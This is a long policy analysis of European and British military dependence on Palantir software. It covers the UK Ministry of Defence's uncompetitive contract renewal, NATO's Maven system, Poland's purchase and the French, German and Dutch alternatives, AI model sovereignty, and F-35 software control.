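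British public bodies normally have to invite competing bids for large contracts. Section 41 of the Procurement Act 2023 lets them award a contract directly if one of the grounds listed in Schedule 5 applies. The ministry relied on two of these grounds, paragraphs 6 and 7, and Pollard quoted both in a written answer for the Ministry of Defence (2026) on 17 February.

Paragraph 6 applies when, for technical reasons, only one supplier can provide what the buyer needs and no reasonable alternative exists. Paragraph 7 allows a buyer to stay with its existing supplier to extend or partly replace something that supplier has already provided, if another firm's product would be different or incompatible and the mismatch would cause "disproportionate technical difficulties in operation or maintenance".

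In the December notice, officials argued that only Palantir could license the ministry's data architecture or fully support it. They said another supplier would have to rebuild that architecture, get it approved again for secret work and retrain the staff. They also said a change would damage interoperability with NATO and allied partners and disrupt current military operations and planning. When an MP asked again why there had been no competition, Pollard, answering for the Ministry of Defence (2026) in March, cited only paragraph 7 and the need for "continuity of critical Defence capabilities".

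Under Paragraph 7, one purchase can become the reason for the next. The ministry buys three years of licences, and its teams begin connecting their databases to the platform. Engineers write definitions that match a frigate's record in one database to its record in another. Security staff approve the results for classified work, and officers learn to plan with the system and stop maintaining their old spreadsheets.

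All of this is sensible and is what the ministry paid for. But when the licences run out, a rival with an equally good and cheaper platform will have none of those connections, approvals or trained users. The ministry would have to pay for them a second time and probably run both systems during the change. Under paragraph 7, it can cite that expense as a reason not to invite the rival to bid. The ministry then signs for another three years, connects more databases and trains more people, so leaving in March 2029 will cost more than it would have in 2025.

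Whether paragraph 6 applies depends heavily on how the buyer describes its need. If the ministry describes its need as support for its Palantir architecture, only Palantir can provide it, but if it describes a way to combine defence data for planning, other companies could at least make an offer. The rules Green believes applied in 2022 barred buyers from artificially narrowing a requirement to avoid competition, but paragraph 6, as Pollard quoted it, has no such condition.

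A law like paragraph 7 is useful because without it an army might have to replace a working command system in the middle of a war when a contract expired. But the ministry was unprepared, even though it knew in 2022 that the agreement would end in three years. The 2022 contract lists an "Exit Management Plan" among its schedules, but the government did not publish the schedules. Green infers that any such plan was not good enough to allow a competition in 2025.

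He may be wrong. The plan might have been usable, and the ministry might simply have liked the product. But if so, the technical difficulties in the December notice were smaller than officials claimed, and the case for skipping a competition was weaker.

Green sees nothing to stop the same thing from happening every three years, perhaps at triple the price each time. The ministry could avoid this by preparing properly for 2029, though its record so far is not encouraging. The problem is an old one in Whitehall. In *Times Radio* (2026), an interview from the defence think tank RUSI, a commentator recalled that departments often "created dependencies" and then "basically had to renew".

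### What ministers promise about the data

Ministers' firmest assurances have been about data. In January 2026 an MP asked how the Ministry of Defence was protecting data in Palantir's software from foreign governments. Pollard replied that the ministry owns all data its staff use or develop in the software, controls the underlying system, and must consent to any change. In February he added that the data stays in the United Kingdom.

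Storing the data in the UK would not by itself protect it from US legal demands, because the US CLOUD Act can apply to data that an American company holds abroad. The ministry's control of the underlying system is better protection, since an American court order to Palantir would have little effect if Palantir did not hold the data and could not access it.

This makes the access of Palantir's staff important. The company places "forward deployed engineers" inside its customers' organisations to adapt the software. In May, Pollard told an MP that these engineers see only the data they need for specific tasks, and that the Ministry of Defence approves and controls their access. If the ministry enforces those limits well, the data assurance is reasonably strong.

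### Could Palantir shut the system down?

An MP put this question to the ministry on 3 February 2026. Pollard replied for the Ministry of Defence (2026) on 11 February that Palantir "cannot unilaterally shut down" the ministry's use of the system or change the ministry's access to its data, and that either step would need the ministry's explicit consent.

The answer shows that Palantir would break its contract if it switched the system off during a dispute over, for example, payment or the use of its software in a particular war. This protection is useful because the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic began with Anthropic wanting a say in how the Pentagon used its product.

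But Pollard attributed the protection to "contractual arrangements", which leaves open what Palantir could do technically. He said the ministry controls the systems on which the software runs, so it probably has its own installed copy, which would normally keep working even if Palantir stopped cooperating. However, some commercial software stops when a licence key expires or when it cannot contact its maker, and Pollard did not say whether Palantir's does.

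He also addressed only what Palantir might do on its own initiative. An American export order like the one that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June would bind Palantir regardless of its British contract. Such an order might leave an installed copy running, but it could stop Palantir from repairing or updating it.

An order like that against Britain is unlikely, because it would cut American forces off from data they share with a close ally and hurt a company on good terms with the administration. But Pollard's answer gives Britain no protection against one.

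Outsiders also cannot check the contractual safeguards. Under the Procurement Act, the ministry should have published the contract within 90 days or announced that it was withholding it for security or commercial reasons. In its *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), the ministry instead offered a redacted copy on request, a procedure that Amin says is not in the Act. When he asked about this, an official blamed an "admin error". The ministry then promised to publish the contract "imminently", but had not done so when his article came out on 12 November.

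According to the same notice, the ministry will measure every three months whether the platform is available, how fast Palantir responds to problems, and whether it meets the requirements of particular programmes and its social commitments, such as creating jobs. None of these indicators measures how easily the ministry could move to another supplier.

### Data, software, models and updates

Ministers tend to answer questions about dependence by talking about data. The ministry owns its data, but this doesn't give it control of the rest of the system, where its position is weaker.

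If the contract ended, the ministry would keep its records. It might also keep the definitions that link them, since Pollard's assurance covers data "developed in" the software. But another company's platform might not be able to use those definitions, which is presumably why officials expected to have to rebuild the architecture. The ministry could own every record about its frigates but lose the tool for working out which ones can sail.

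The ministry rents the software from Palantir, and its right to use it presumably ends in March 2029 unless the contract provides for a longer period. The 2022 agreement linked the ministry's usage rights to the unpublished exit schedule, so the ministry may have some right to keep using the software after that. But without Palantir's engineers, it would struggle to fix anything that broke.

AI models are easier to replace than Palantir's platform, as the Pentagon showed when it moved Maven, its own Palantir system, off Claude. Britain could presumably switch models in the same way if Palantir supported the replacement. It could still choose only from models that Palantir offers and that American law lets their makers supply.

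Pollard told the Commons that Palantir can make no changes to the software without the ministry's consent, which protects commanders from finding that a familiar tool behaves differently on the morning of an operation. But City AM's *UK defence chief* reports a speech in June by Sir Richard Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, who said they must exploit new models "as they are updated every six months or quicker" or lose. By that standard, a system without updates would soon be a poor one. It would also miss security fixes, and the ministry can't make the improvements itself.

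Operational independence is military planners' term for the ability to use, repair and change a system without another state's consent or help. Going by ministers' statements, Britain can use the system for the length of the contract, but it depends on an American company to repair and improve it.

### The critics and the government's reply

Critics raised most of these points in a Commons debate on 10 February, recorded in full in Hansard, Parliament's official record (*Ministry of Defence*, 2026). James Cartlidge, the Conservative defence spokesman and a former procurement minister, had forced Pollard to answer questions. Cartlidge's main concern was Peter Mandelson, the sacked British ambassador to Washington, whose lobbying firm, Global Counsel, had worked for Palantir.

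Cartlidge asked whether the firm had given Palantir access to ministers that British competitors lacked. He also asked about a meeting in February 2025 between the prime minister, Mandelson and Palantir, and whether anyone had taken minutes. Pollard said that Mandelson had no influence and that Healey alone had made the decision. He left the question of the minutes to Downing Street.

Other MPs asked about lock-in. Lauren Sullivan, from Pollard's Labour Party, asked whether the ministry had an exit strategy. Pollard replied that the ministry takes lock-in "very seriously" and described its control of the data. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, quoted the ministry's notice and accused Palantir of "hiking up the price". Pollard told him that the ministry keeps all contracts under review and wants more British AI companies to work in defence. He did not describe an exit strategy in either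 answer.

The Labour MP Clive Lewis wanted Britain to move away from companies close to President Trump. He cited the Swiss army, which he said had rejected Palantir on national security grounds. Pollard answered that the United States is Britain's closest security partner. He added that the government would buy abroad where no British firm could do the work or where a foreign one offered something "faster, better or cheaper".

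That is a reasonable rule for buying software, but the ministry has not tested Palantir against it. *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), from Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, disputes the idea that only Palantir can provide this kind of software to public bodies. The committee called Palantir's growing presence an "unacceptable point of weakness" and argued that lock-in is not inevitable. Its evidence came from civilian government, where work is less secret and users aren't planning military operations, so a supplier that suits a hospital might not suit a military headquarters. A competition was the obvious way to find out, but the ministry has never held one for either agreement.

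The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, argued in Civil Service World that month that Britain cannot become a truly sovereign digital state without its own industry. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* lists some of the committee's remedies, including compulsory new competitions and open standards. Open standards would help with the frigate problem, because a rival supplier could then read the definitions the ministry's engineers had written. In September, Tinline (2026) made a related case about defence in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, published in Chatham House's magazine. He accepts that the United States offers the most advanced technology and that using it reduces sovereignty, but thinks Britain can develop its own AI without giving up its autonomy or the alliance.

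In September 2025 the ministry asked Palantir and five other members of a council where officials meet large defence suppliers how it could buy software faster, according to records obtained by Amin and Geoghegan (2026, *Revealed*). Louis Mosley, Palantir's UK head, presented the resulting report to Pollard in February, two months after the company won its contract.

One proposal was that the ministry "should be able to scale proven contracts without new competitions". This would extend the logic of paragraph 7 by favouring existing suppliers. Slow procurement is a real problem that also hurts smaller firms, but reducing paperwork would help any supplier, whereas this proposal mainly helps those with contracts to expand. Officials rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright and reported "significant progress" on the rest.

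The government's position has since become less clear. Andy Burnham, now prime minister, wants Britain to have more control over its digital systems. But in August, *Burnham wants digital sovereignty in London, but is courting Palantir* (Lubrano, 2026) pointed out that he had inherited several Palantir contracts. Around the start of October, the Financial Times reported that the government was looking for British alternatives. By November, reports suggested that Burnham would extend Palantir's health service contract for at least two more years.

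Palantir is not on the Cabinet Office's list of 36 "strategic suppliers", which includes Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Each company on the list has a senior representative who oversees its dealings across government. Pollard called Palantir a strategic supplier to his ministry in February, but in March the Cabinet Office said it had no plans to add the company to the list.

### Project Asgard and other suppliers

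The British Army has shown that it can combine suppliers. In May 2025, during a NATO exercise in Estonia, it tested Project Asgard, a network that finds targets, suggests weapons and passes the information to the people who will fire them. Asgard is part of the £1 billion Digital Targeting Web programme, which is meant to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across the armed forces.

Drone Wars' *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025) describes how the parts fitted together. Lattice, software from the American company Anduril, linked the units in a communications network. Altra, from the German company Helsing, identified targets. PRIISM handled legal review, estimated harm to civilians and matched weapons to targets. The army could then strike with Helsing's HX-2 attack drone or the DART 250, a British-made jet drone with a range of 250 kilometres. General Sir Roly Walker,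 the head of the army, said the process now took seconds or minutes instead of hours or days.

Drone Wars campaigns against such weapons and doubts that the results of a controlled exercise would hold in a city. It also cites a press report that the network could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule this out in future. These objections are serious, but they don't weaken Asgard as evidence that Britain can buy from several countries for a single system.

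If Anduril withdrew, the army would need another way to link its units, but it would keep Helsing's target recognition and the British drone. Losing Palantir would disrupt more of the ministry's work at once. Asgard was also a prototype, without a decade of accumulated records and trained users, so officials could choose each part separately. But if the army builds the full network around Lattice, Anduril's software could become as hard to replace as Palantir's.

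The ministry also buys AI from British companies. It has a ministry-wide agreement with Mind Foundry, an Oxford firm, for AI software, data products and technical help, according to Stotles' *Mind Foundry Enterprise Agreement (UK5) Transparency Notice*. The ministry can spend up to £19.9 million under the agreement, about a twelfth of the value of the Palantir contract. As it did for Palantir, the ministry published a transparency notice, which precedes an award without competition. Officials can therefore use direct awards to help a British company grow.

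### What the sovereign AI programme offers defence

Sovereign AI is AI whose models, data, computing and legal control a state either holds itself or can secure against a foreign cut-off. According to Drone Wars' *Killing By Code*, the British government has set up a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit to build capacity in "the most strategically important areas". As technology secretary, Peter Kyle pushed the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, towards defence work. Drone Wars objects that this will detract from research with wider social benefits.

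So far the programme offers defence money for general capacity and more of the institute's research time. It does not yet seem to offer anything the armed forces could use in place of Palantir or an American model. The government's budget is also modest for the task. By Colbert's count, the British state has spent or committed about £992 million with Palantir alone since 2014, roughly twice the unit's budget for the whole economy.

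Even a good British model would solve only part of the ministry's problem. If the unit paid for a model that could read intelligence reports as well as Claude, the ministry might run it inside Palantir's platform. An American order could not then withdraw the model, but the ministry would still need Palantir's licence and engineers for the rest of the platform. Replacing the platform would take a different kind of investment, mostly in routine work such as connecting databases and passing security checks.

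Policy elsewhere in government isn't aimed at that work either. Parliament's science committee complained that the government has not clearly defined technological sovereignty, so it is unclear whether a defence data platform would count as strategically important. The committee also drew on a proposal, described in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026), to reserve part of public AI spending for British-owned firms, but the quota would leave out defence.

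The committee asked ministers to publish a fully costed plan for the health service to leave Palantir by the end of 2026. The Ministry of Defence would need a similar plan well before March 2029. A new supplier would have to connect the databases, win security approval and train staff while the forces were still using Palantir's software every day, and the ministry would have to pay both companies until the switch was complete.

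## NATO's Maven system and the European search for alternatives

NATO bought Palantir's Maven system for its operational headquarters in March 2025. Nine months later, the British Ministry of Defence gave compatibility with NATO as one reason for keeping Palantir without inviting other bids. Other members now have to decide whether their armed forces should run the same software as the headquarters they would fight under. Poland has bought it, while France, Germany and the Netherlands are looking for European alternatives.

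### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. Google, the first contractor, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir won a five-year, $480 million US Army contract for its version in 2024, and has since announced that the ceiling has risen to almost $1.3 billion. These figures come from AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), an account of a speech by Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs Maven at NATO.

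Suppose a drone films a forest road near the Lithuanian border, a satellite photographs the same area an hour later, and a radar picks up movement there. Without a shared system, three teams review the data separately, and someone has to notice that they are all tracking the same column of vehicles. Maven puts the feeds on one map. A recognition model marks shapes that look like tanks, and the software merges the sightings into a single object, using the kind of ontology Palantir built for the British ministry. A staff officer checks the result, sees which friendly units could reach the column, and passes the target to one of them.

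Maven can also enforce the conditions that countries place on the data they share. In AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the programme's head of AI, gave the example of a commercial image that a member state has marked "not for targeting". Maven can keep that image out of the targeting screens so that nobody uses it by mistake, whereas a written rule would depend on every officer remembering it.

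American forces have used Maven on the largest scale. AFCEA cites reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That figure indicates how fast the system works, but not how many targets were correctly chosen.

### From purchase to daily use

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys technology for the alliance, finalised its purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025. It had set out the requirement six months earlier, making this one of the fastest procurements in NATO's history, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). NATO did not disclose the price. American regional commands around the world were already using Maven heavily, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

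Rozouvan (2025) reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies had agreed to buy the system directly from Palantir, without competing bids, and that NATO's military headquarters described it as already proven in nine member countries. The governments now looking for alternatives therefore presumably accepted Maven for the shared headquarters. Use in nine countries was a good reason to trust the product, but a competition would have made Palantir offer its price and exit terms against a rival's, even if it had won.

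NATO runs an annual interoperability exercise called CWIX, where members connect their systems to find out what fails. An official told Rozouvan that, for technical reasons, Maven would only be demonstrated at the 2025 exercise, not formally tested alongside the other systems. NATO headquarters therefore began relying on Maven before the alliance had formally tested it at CWIX with its members' software.

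Use has spread quickly since then. Staff first used Maven in an exercise in May 2025, and that August more than 100 people trained on it at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, an exercise centre in Norway, according to the centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). The system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 and received security approval for NATO's classified network. By then David's team of eight had connected 15 other NATO systems to it, and it had more than 10,000 users. NATO next plans to install it in every headquarters under Allied Command Operations, which is responsible for NATO's military operations, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

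Vice Admiral Morley was less enthusiastic than David. He told Janes, a defence publisher, that NATO was "at the foothills" of understanding what Maven could do, and urged care in how staff enter and extract data.

David responds to worries about dependence by saying that NATO has "full sovereignty" over the system. It runs on NATO servers in a NATO data centre, and the alliance owns the data and controls every update. Palantir has also assured Europeans that nobody in America can switch the system off remotely, according to a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report on InternetUA. These safeguards are better than a rented cloud service would give. But while NATO can refuse an update, it can't write its own if Palantir stops sending them.

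An American export order like the June 2026 one against Anthropic could deprive NATO of Maven. That would be a strange step, because NATO's top commander is an American general who would lose the use of his own planning system. A national army that ran Maven itself would have less protection, because Washington could stop its updates with much less harm to American forces.

### What a member's own system must do

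If a Dutch brigade uses Dutch software to spot a column of vehicles that NATO's headquarters at Brunssum needs to know about, the brigade must first have an approved connection to NATO's classified network. The software must then put the sighting into a format that Maven can read and label it with how secret it is and who may see it.

Both sides must also mean the same thing by the same words. If the Dutch software marks a vehicle as "identified" as soon as a model recognises it, while the headquarters reserves that word for vehicles that a person has checked, a correctly formatted message could send a gunner a target that no one has checked. Lieutenant Colonel George Cushman, an analyst at NATO, told a conference that allies need common authoritative data as well as a common language, according to NTSA's *NATO needs to speak one data language* (2025).

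NATO has standards for most of this. APP-11 sets out message formats, and a family of specifications called Federated Mission Networking covers how allied systems connect and work together from the first day of a mission. Two of NATO's formal standardisation agreements (STANAGs), 4774 and 4778, govern how a system writes a secrecy label and how it attaches that label to data. David has said that Maven complies with both (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*).

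Any company can build to these standards, so governments can choose their vendor. Members test more than 600 systems at CWIX and fix faults as they find them, according to NATO's Allied Command Transformation. If the Dutch software passes, the brigade can send its sighting to Brunssum without buying anything from Palantir. However, the two STANAGs that David mentioned cover only labels. Maven can use the labels to determine who may see the Dutch sighting, but not where the sighting belongs in Palantir's ontology, so someone still has to write that mapping and update it whenever either system changes.

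If the brigade ran Maven too, it and Brunssum could see the same object. When an analyst at headquarters corrected the number of vehicles, the brigade's map could change at once. Brigade officers could also use the applications that NATO staff build inside Maven, which numbered more than 50 by June 2026. A brigade using another system can receive an application's results if they fit a standard message, but it can't open the application and work in it.

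Each new application therefore makes staying outside a little more of a disadvantage, even though no rule requires anybody to join. Standards can't easily keep up. Lubecke said that Federated Mission Networking began with problems in Afghanistan and has made slow, difficult progress for a decade, while his team reaches its milestones in days or weeks. He helps run Maven, so he has reason to favour the comparison, but one would expect slow progress on rules that 32 governments have to agree on.

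Lubecke would like to offer NATO's ontology to the rest of the alliance, and the effect depends on how NATO shares it. NATO could publish the definitions in an open format, so that Helsing or Thales could build software that reads and writes the same objects. This would make the best part of the product a standard. If members can get the ontology only by running Palantir's software, then whatever Lubecke intends, the offer is closer to a sales channel for Palantir.

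The Maven team says it welcomes other companies, and it has connected tools from firms in France, Germany, Finland and the UK. NATO's start-up accelerator, DIANA, picked ten more prototypes from 425 applications. A small Finnish company can reach NATO's headquarters this way without a sales team in every capital. But its tool has to work through Palantir's interfaces, and the company would have to adapt the tool if NATO left Maven.

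The best European evidence for relying on standards comes from SitaWare, a command system made by the Danish company Systematic. NATO is using SitaWare for its own land forces command under a 2024 contract, and the system reached its first stage of operation in June 2025, according to defence-industry.eu's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability for land command and control* (2025). Systematic says a joint German and Dutch corps commands units from 12 nations on one shared map, while each nation keeps its own system.

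That arrangement is close to what Germany and the Netherlands would need if they rejected Maven. But Systematic is promoting its own product, and it reports that more than 20 NATO members use SitaWare nationally. Some of the cooperation it describes may work because armies bought the same Danish software. The Danish example still shows that the alliance can standardise on a European product.

### Poland's choice

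Poland signed a contract with Palantir on 27 November 2026 and will pay about $300 million over five years for Maven, which the Polish forces will call Saturn. Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, the defence minister, called the deal "a watershed moment", according to The News International's *Poland signs major $300 million contract with Palantir over five years* (2026).

Poland's official criteria for assessing Maven included its functional and technical compatibility with NATO's operational and strategic commands, according to an army-run news service quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026). The service also said that Poland's intelligence services had checked the software and that the armed forces would fully control access to the system and its data.

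Quality mattered too. Świerczyński (2026) writes in *Czar czy czort?*, an analysis in the weekly Polityka, that the army had studied Maven for three years and was also trying to build its own system, but could not have matched Palantir's within a few years. Poland would therefore probably have bought Maven even if NATO had chosen something else, and the compatibility requirement mostly confirmed a decision that officials already had good reasons to make. A Polish system that performed just as well but needed a translator for every exchange with headquarters would have been harder to justify.

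Activists and some politicians marched to the presidential palace in early November to demand an independent public audit of the risks and a parliamentary debate before any deal with Palantir was signed. *Experts criticize Poland's deal with Palantir* (Warsaw Business Journal, 2026) reports criticism of the completed deal and names Palantir's Polish subsidiary as the other party to the contract. A local subsidiary may make disputes easier to handle, but the software remains subject to American export law, which applies to the product regardless of who sells it.

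Świerczyński calls the purchase a "subscription". When it ends in 2031, Polish officers will have spent years building their plans and data around Saturn, and the ministry will face the same problem the British ministry faced in 2025. Poland could prepare now by requiring Palantir to hand over the ontology in a form another supplier can use.

### France, Germany and the Netherlands

Reuters described the search for alternatives in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026), published on 16 November. The Jerusalem Post carried the report the next day under the title *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*.

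France is developing its own platform, Arcadia. Alexandre Lahousse, deputy head of the French defence procurement agency, told Reuters that Arcadia would use several suppliers, that the agency planned to award at least some contracts by the end of 2026, and that a version would be ready for field use by mid-2027. Using several suppliers should make it easier to replace any one of them, provided the French state controls the interfaces between them. If one company ends up owning the part that connects the rest of the system, France will have the same problem as Britain.

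French forces tested Arcadia during a NATO exercise in 2026. AFCEA quotes General Patrick Justel, the deputy chief of the army staff, who presented Arcadia as a response to Maven and asked whether France should adopt the American system "blindly" or look for other solutions. The test shows that France has working software, but the case for Arcadia would be stronger if France published how well the software exchanged data with Maven.

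Germany also wants a platform in 2027 and has drawn up a shortlist of German and other European products that excludes Palantir. A person familiar with the decision told Reuters that none of the candidates matches Palantir, but that they would be good enough, would keep the data under national control, and should meet about 80 per cent of the forces' needs within a year.

The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because it comes from one anonymous source and has no public breakdown. Germany loses little by waiting if the missing fifth consists of convenient features, such as automatic drafting of briefings, but the loss is serious if it includes merging sightings from different sensors quickly enough to hit a moving target. The figure is also what suppliers expect to deliver in a year, and software projects often run late.

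The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants to replace it with a European product within two years. The lower house of parliament called for this in the spring. Derk Boswijk, the minister for arms procurement, told Reuters that the military was meeting potential suppliers and would probably need both Dutch and other European companies. He said Europe has a great deal of expertise in AI and decision-making, but that it is "very fragmented".

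Several companies want to supply an alternative. Helsing, the German firm whose software identified targets in Britain's Project Asgard, launched a military intelligence system called Clarity in November. Helsing says it could deliver a first version within months to the German brigade stationed in Lithuania, one of the units most likely to be on the front line in a war with Russia. The French companies Thales and Safran and the Paris start-up Comand AI are developing similar software. According to a business magazine article linked in ai-monitor's *#weristhierderdumme #palantir* (2026), the arms maker Rheinmetall and the telecoms company Deutsche Telekom are also planning a German alternative.

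The Lithuanian brigade would be a better test of standards than most units because it would fight under NATO command beside allies using other software. If it used Clarity, it would have to send sightings to headquarters running Maven and receive warnings and orders back. General Christian Freuding, the head of the German army, has asked whether different platforms could work together smoothly, how the army would protect its data, and who would train the AI.

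None of the three governments appears to have announced a winner by early December. The most prominent contract to follow the Reuters report was Poland's with Palantir.

### The case for staying with Maven

General Alexus Grynkewich, the American who commands NATO's forces, told Reuters he had not yet found anything else that could combine and interpret such varied data as flexibly as Maven. He is not neutral, since he comes from the armed forces that developed Maven with Palantir and his headquarters runs it, but he has also used the system. Some European government and military officials agree that no company on the continent matches Palantir's scale or operational experience. Politico reached a similar conclusion about ChapsVision and Thales, according to a Ukrainian summary on iPress.

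Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, made the argument much more aggressively in Warsaw on the day Poland signed. He accused officials who turn away from American technology of recklessness while speaking to European journalists, according to *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026). *Demi idiots* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that he also called Europe's innovation officials "half-idiots or cowards". *Palantir chief says France's digital sovereignty push 'backfiring'* (Kitson, 2026) describes how Karp had already complained in September that French restrictions were "backfiring", after France's domestic intelligence agency replaced Palantir with ChapsVision. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, was more polite in October, when he told Coulter (2026), in *Palantir chief*, that Europeans must "accept some dependency"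 on American technology.

Despite his insults, Karp has a serious point. An army that gives up a working system for a less capable one accepts a weakness now to avoid a danger that may never come. If Russia attacked in 2027, German soldiers would be worse off with a platform that did four-fifths of the job, and its supplier's independence would do little to make up for that.

The German blog ai-monitor answered Karp by arguing that dependence is itself a military risk, citing the CLOUD Act and Washington's ability to use export and licensing rules as leverage. The CLOUD Act matters less where a ministry controls its own servers, but export rules still apply.

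The Estonian think tank ICDS argues in *Europeanising NATO: Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that European allies must be able to use advanced AI in defence without the United States. This need grows as Washington reduces its forces in Europe. A European headquarters might one day have to run an operation that the US has chosen to stay out of, and updates to Maven would be less certain then than in an American-led war.

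Europeans can also answer that Palantir's software matured partly because of its customers. Armies used early versions, found the faults and paid the company to fix them. European governments have contributed a lot to this process, and Palantir holds €1.4 billion of contracts across the continent, according to *‘A new kind of power’* (Brommersma and Cadwalladr, 2026). If ministries refuse to use European systems until they match Maven, those systems are unlikely to get the use they need to catch up.

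The choice depends largely on which danger a government expects first. Poland borders Russia and Ukraine and wants the most capable system immediately, while the Dutch can more easily spend two years on a replacement. A country can also reduce the risk by running both, keeping Maven for work with NATO headquarters and its own platform for national forces. But it would pay twice for licences, training and security checks, and its officers would have to translate between the two systems when time is shortest.

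### What a home-grown system gives up in model quality

An ally can leave Palantir without having to use a worse AI model, because the platform and the model are separate products. A German platform could run an American model if the maker agreed and American law allowed it. But an ally that builds its own platform to avoid an American cut-off is unlikely to want to depend on a model that Washington could withdraw. An open-weight model is the natural choice, because the ally's defence ministry can download and keep it.

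In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to calculate that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Moonshot is Chinese, so a European ministry that relies on open-weight models roughly doubles its lag if it rules out Chinese ones.

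A defence ministry would have reasons to rule out Chinese models. A copy on the ministry's own computers can't send data to Beijing if engineers isolate it properly, but nobody can inspect its billions of parameters and be sure that it won't behave badly in some rare situation. American partners might also refuse to connect to a system that contained a Chinese model.

The three-to-six-month lag of open-weight models is short by military standards. David's team needed almost six months to get Maven approved for NATO's secure network, and he called that a record. An army that took as long to approve a new model would be using something half a year old whichever model it chose. An open-weight model's lag would add to that delay, so an army using Ergo might be a full year behind the newest model on the market.

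Averages can also hide larger differences in particular skills. In the simulated network break-in that British and American testers ran in July, an earlier Kimi model typically got a little over halfway, while the strongest American models nearly finished. A ministry that wanted AI to defend its networks might therefore lose more than Raschka's figures suggest. The difference should matter much less for spotting tanks in drone video, which usually depends on smaller, specialised models trained on military images.

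France has a European option in Mistral, a Paris company that sells AI models and publishes the weights of many of them. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives its services access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. Helsing and Mistral had announced a partnership on defence AI a year earlier. Raschka ranks Kimi first among open-weight models, so Mistral's open models must be more than three months behind the leaders. But French officials can talk directly to Mistral's engineers and ask for versions that suit military work.

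NATO's Maven, the system France is trying to avoid, can run any AI model, and NATO lists Mistral's among those already supported. A member that buys Maven can therefore use a European model, but would still depend on Palantir for the rest of the system. If Arcadia arrives on schedule, France could have a French model on a French platform by mid-2027, probably running on American-designed chips.

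## The F-35 and uncrewed wingmen: who may change the software

A defence ministry can buy a new command platform and run it alongside the old one for a while, but it can't do that with a fighter's software, which comes with the aircraft and which usually only the maker can rewrite. The longest record of this problem comes from the F-35, the stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. Britain threatened to leave the programme over software access in 2006, and in 2025 European newspapers were still asking whether Washington could disable the jets.

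### What a partner controls

Much of the F-35's value lies in software that combines readings from its sensors and identifies targets while the jet gives off very little signal of its own. Lockheed and the US government keep the source code, so a British engineer who thinks the jet is slow to distinguish a decoy from a real radar can't rewrite that part of the program. The Royal Air Force can report the problem and hope Lockheed fixes it in a later update.

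Partners have more say over mission data files, which hold the information that lets the jet and its pilot recognise, locate and counter threats in the electromagnetic spectrum (King, *Canada raises flag joining international reprogramming lab team*). If Russia fields a new air defence radar, the jet's receivers may detect its signal but not identify it. Specialists have to describe the signal in the file, test the new version and send it to the squadrons. Ground crews then load it from a portable hard drive before take-off, according to the aviation news service AIN (2020). The jet also uses the file to plot the route on which enemy radars are least likely to detect it, so a pilot with an old file may fly straight towards a radar that isn't in it.

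British and Australian specialists prepare their countries' mission data files, and Canada's, in a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that the British and Australian governments fund equally. In April 2024 the laboratory became No. 80 Squadron, with staff from both air forces and the Royal Navy, according to DVIDS (2024), the US military's media service. The US Air Force also runs a unit that programs and tests mission data for partners including the Netherlands, Japan and Poland, who pay the full cost. The unit lists the UK and Australia among the countries it supports, and American policy bars all those countries from independent testing outside the continental United States. British officers can therefore decide what goes into a British file, but they do the work on an American base and under American testing rules.

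Partners control much less of the supply chain. TWZ, an American defence news site, reports in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* that Lockheed holds the rights to key technical data and limits which repairs anyone else may do. Many electronic units are sealed for export control reasons, and partners must send faulty ones to a designated facility. A cloud-based logistics network, originally ALIS and then its replacement ODIN, orders parts, carries mission data to the jets and carries back recordings from each flight. Several countries have built firewalls to keep some of their data out of the shared network.

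### The British threat of 2006

In early 2006 the programme's eight foreign partners were negotiating an agreement on producing, maintaining and later upgrading the jet. On 14 March Lord Drayson, Britain's defence procurement minister, told Congress that Britain would not sign without the technology it needed to operate and sustain its aircraft. Australian officials made the same demand, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*. The Washington Times (2006) valued the British order at $21 billion for 150 aircraft and reported that Britain wanted full access to the jet's critical computer codes. The newspaper said that without the codes, the Americans would effectively control the aircraft and could have them "switched off" without warning.

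The dispute reached the president and the prime minister. On 12 December Drayson signed, saying he had received the assurances Britain needed for "operational sovereignty", FlightGlobal reported. In a statement carried by DefenceTalk, the Ministry of Defence said the assurances covered the technology needed to operate the jet safely and to "maintain, repair and upgrade it".

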